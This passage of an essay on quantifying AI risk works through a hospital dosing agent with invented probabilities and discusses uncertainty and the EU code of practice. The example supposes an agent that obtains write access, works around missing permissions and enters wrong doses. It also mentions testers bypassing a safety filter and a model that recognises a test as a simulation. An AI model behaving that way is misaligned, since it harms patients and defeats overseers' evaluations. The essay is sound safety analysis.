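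The assessors then write scenarios that lead step by step from an initiating event to a harm. They rate the harm on six levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, using measures such as deaths and economic damage. Unlike the severity classes in ISO 26262, this scale can distinguish one wrong dose from 5,000. They also rate the likelihood of the harm within a chosen period on nine levels. The highest level covers odds between 1:1 and 1:10, and the lowest covers anything less likely than one in a trillion. A table converts each pair of ratings into a risk level from 0 to 9.

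The assessors do not need a long record of accidents, because they estimate each step from whatever evidence bears on it. In an example from the paper, testers get past a safety filter in 30 per cent of attempts. The assessors treat this as partial evidence for one step and consider how closely the test matches their scenario. Evidence that the system lacks an essential ability can justify a lower estimate. Assessors working in a team first make separate estimates, then discuss their reasoning where the estimates differ widely, and keep the highest estimate that remains.

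The table applies the method to one way the hospital agent could injure a patient, with invented probabilities.

| Step | Probability, given the steps before it | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is too eager to finish its task | 1 in 1,000 sessions | Tests on typical tasks |
| It obtains write access | 1 in 2 | Trials in a copy of the hospital's systems |
| It enters a wrong dose | 1 in 100 | Replays of past cases |
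| Staff miss the error | 1 in 5 | Planted errors |
| The patient is seriously injured | 1 in 20 | Medical records |

Multiplying the five probabilities gives one serious injury in 20 million sessions, or about a 1.8 per cent chance per year for a hospital with 1,000 sessions a day. The rate from this pathway alone would be five times the budget of one in 100 million sessions.

The second step is exposure, which the method requires as the probability that the agent has write access when it is faulty. An assessor who instead used the ordinary rate of write access from usage records, 0.5 per cent, would calculate one injury in 2 billion sessions, and the agent would appear to use only 5 per cent of its budget.

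Some steps may share a cause, such as the agent's tendency to push ahead. For clusters of related pathways, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of one event depends on others. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes the same tool for setting cyber risk thresholds. If the hospital found that its agent often worked around missing permissions, it could use a network to estimate how much more often the agent would guess doses.

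### Looking for new pathways

Historical failure rates don't cover routes to harm that nobody has seen before. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore have assessors work forwards from the system's abilities and backwards from possible harms. If the hospital starts from an overdosed patient, for example, it might realise that the agent could enter every dose correctly but record the wrong body weight, which another program then uses to calculate a dose. The hospital would miss this if it started from the agent entering a dose.

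Assessors can also consider how two aspects interact. Twenty aspects form 190 pairs, which a team could review, but 1,140 groups of three. For these larger groups, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend that assessors use known threats and ones they can imagine, rather than check every combination. They also list ways harm can spread or grow, such as small errors accumulating or many organisations relying on similar models. They acknowledge that their method, like all others, cannot fully deal with unknown risks.

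Even the known pathways can add up to more risk than the summary shows. For each group of aspects, the tool reports the highest risk level among its scenarios, which keeps a serious scenario from disappearing in an average. But if 100 independent pathways each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the same injury in a year, the chance that at least one does is about 1 per cent, and the summary would still show the level for 1 in 10,000. An attentive reader could notice this instance of the splitting problem in a separate table that counts the scenarios at each level, but an outcome budget requires engineers to add the pathways up.

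### Are the numbers too precise?

Suppose each of the five probabilities in the hospital example could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent, the estimate of one injury in 20 million sessions is typically uncertain by a factor of about 12. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 240 million, which is within the budget, to one in 1.7 million, which is 60 times over it. If all five errors point the same way, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of up to 243. Giving the hospital's managers the estimate without its uncertainty would mislead them.

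Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them to compare risks from different fields. They also doubt that one number can represent a risk that may arise through many interacting scenarios. Wisakanto and colleagues concede that people find it hard to tell small probabilities apart, that examples in the tool may limit what assessors imagine, and that another team may not reproduce the results exactly. They therefore use broad bands and require assessors to write down their evidence and assumptions so that others can challenge them.

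Estimates remain uncertain when words replace numbers, because people can interpret "unlikely" in very different ways. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, allows both words and numbers. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers can express a risk estimate as a score such as "moderate", as a combination of words such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or as ranges of probability and financial damage. The code also includes risk modelling, in which developers work out how a model could lead to concrete harm. They therefore need scenarios, but not a shared catalogue of situations or a measured frequency for each one.

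The code does require a safety margin when developers decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, later improvements in those abilities, and safeguards that stop working or users get around. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers often leave such margins out. To cover the twelvefold uncertainty, the hospital would have to reject the agent unless the estimate were below one injury in 1.2 billion sessions.

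There is a good case for combining the methods, because they use different evidence and apply at different times. Before buying the agent, the hospital could trace pathways to injury and assume the worst for any step it cannot measure. In this example, setting write access to 100 per cent only doubles the estimated risk. The hospital could repeat the assessment whenever a new model crosses its capability threshold, then compare injuries in service with its budget. Ziosi and colleagues describe research that already combines two of these methods, using benchmark results to estimate the steps in nine models of cyber risk.

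However, agreement between methods is weak evidence if they share a source. If the agent recognised that a test was a simulation, the capability result and the probability estimate could both be distorted in the same direction, and a hospital that used both would repeat the same error.

Rough estimates are more dependable for comparing two designs than for deciding whether either is safe enough. If requiring a pharmacist to release every dose reduces the share of errors that staff miss from 1 in 5 to 1 in 50, the risk from this pathway falls tenfold, even if the estimates of the other four probabilities are badly wrong. This holds as long as the new check does not change those probabilities. It could change them if doctors took less care with the records the agent relies on because they knew a pharmacist would check the result.
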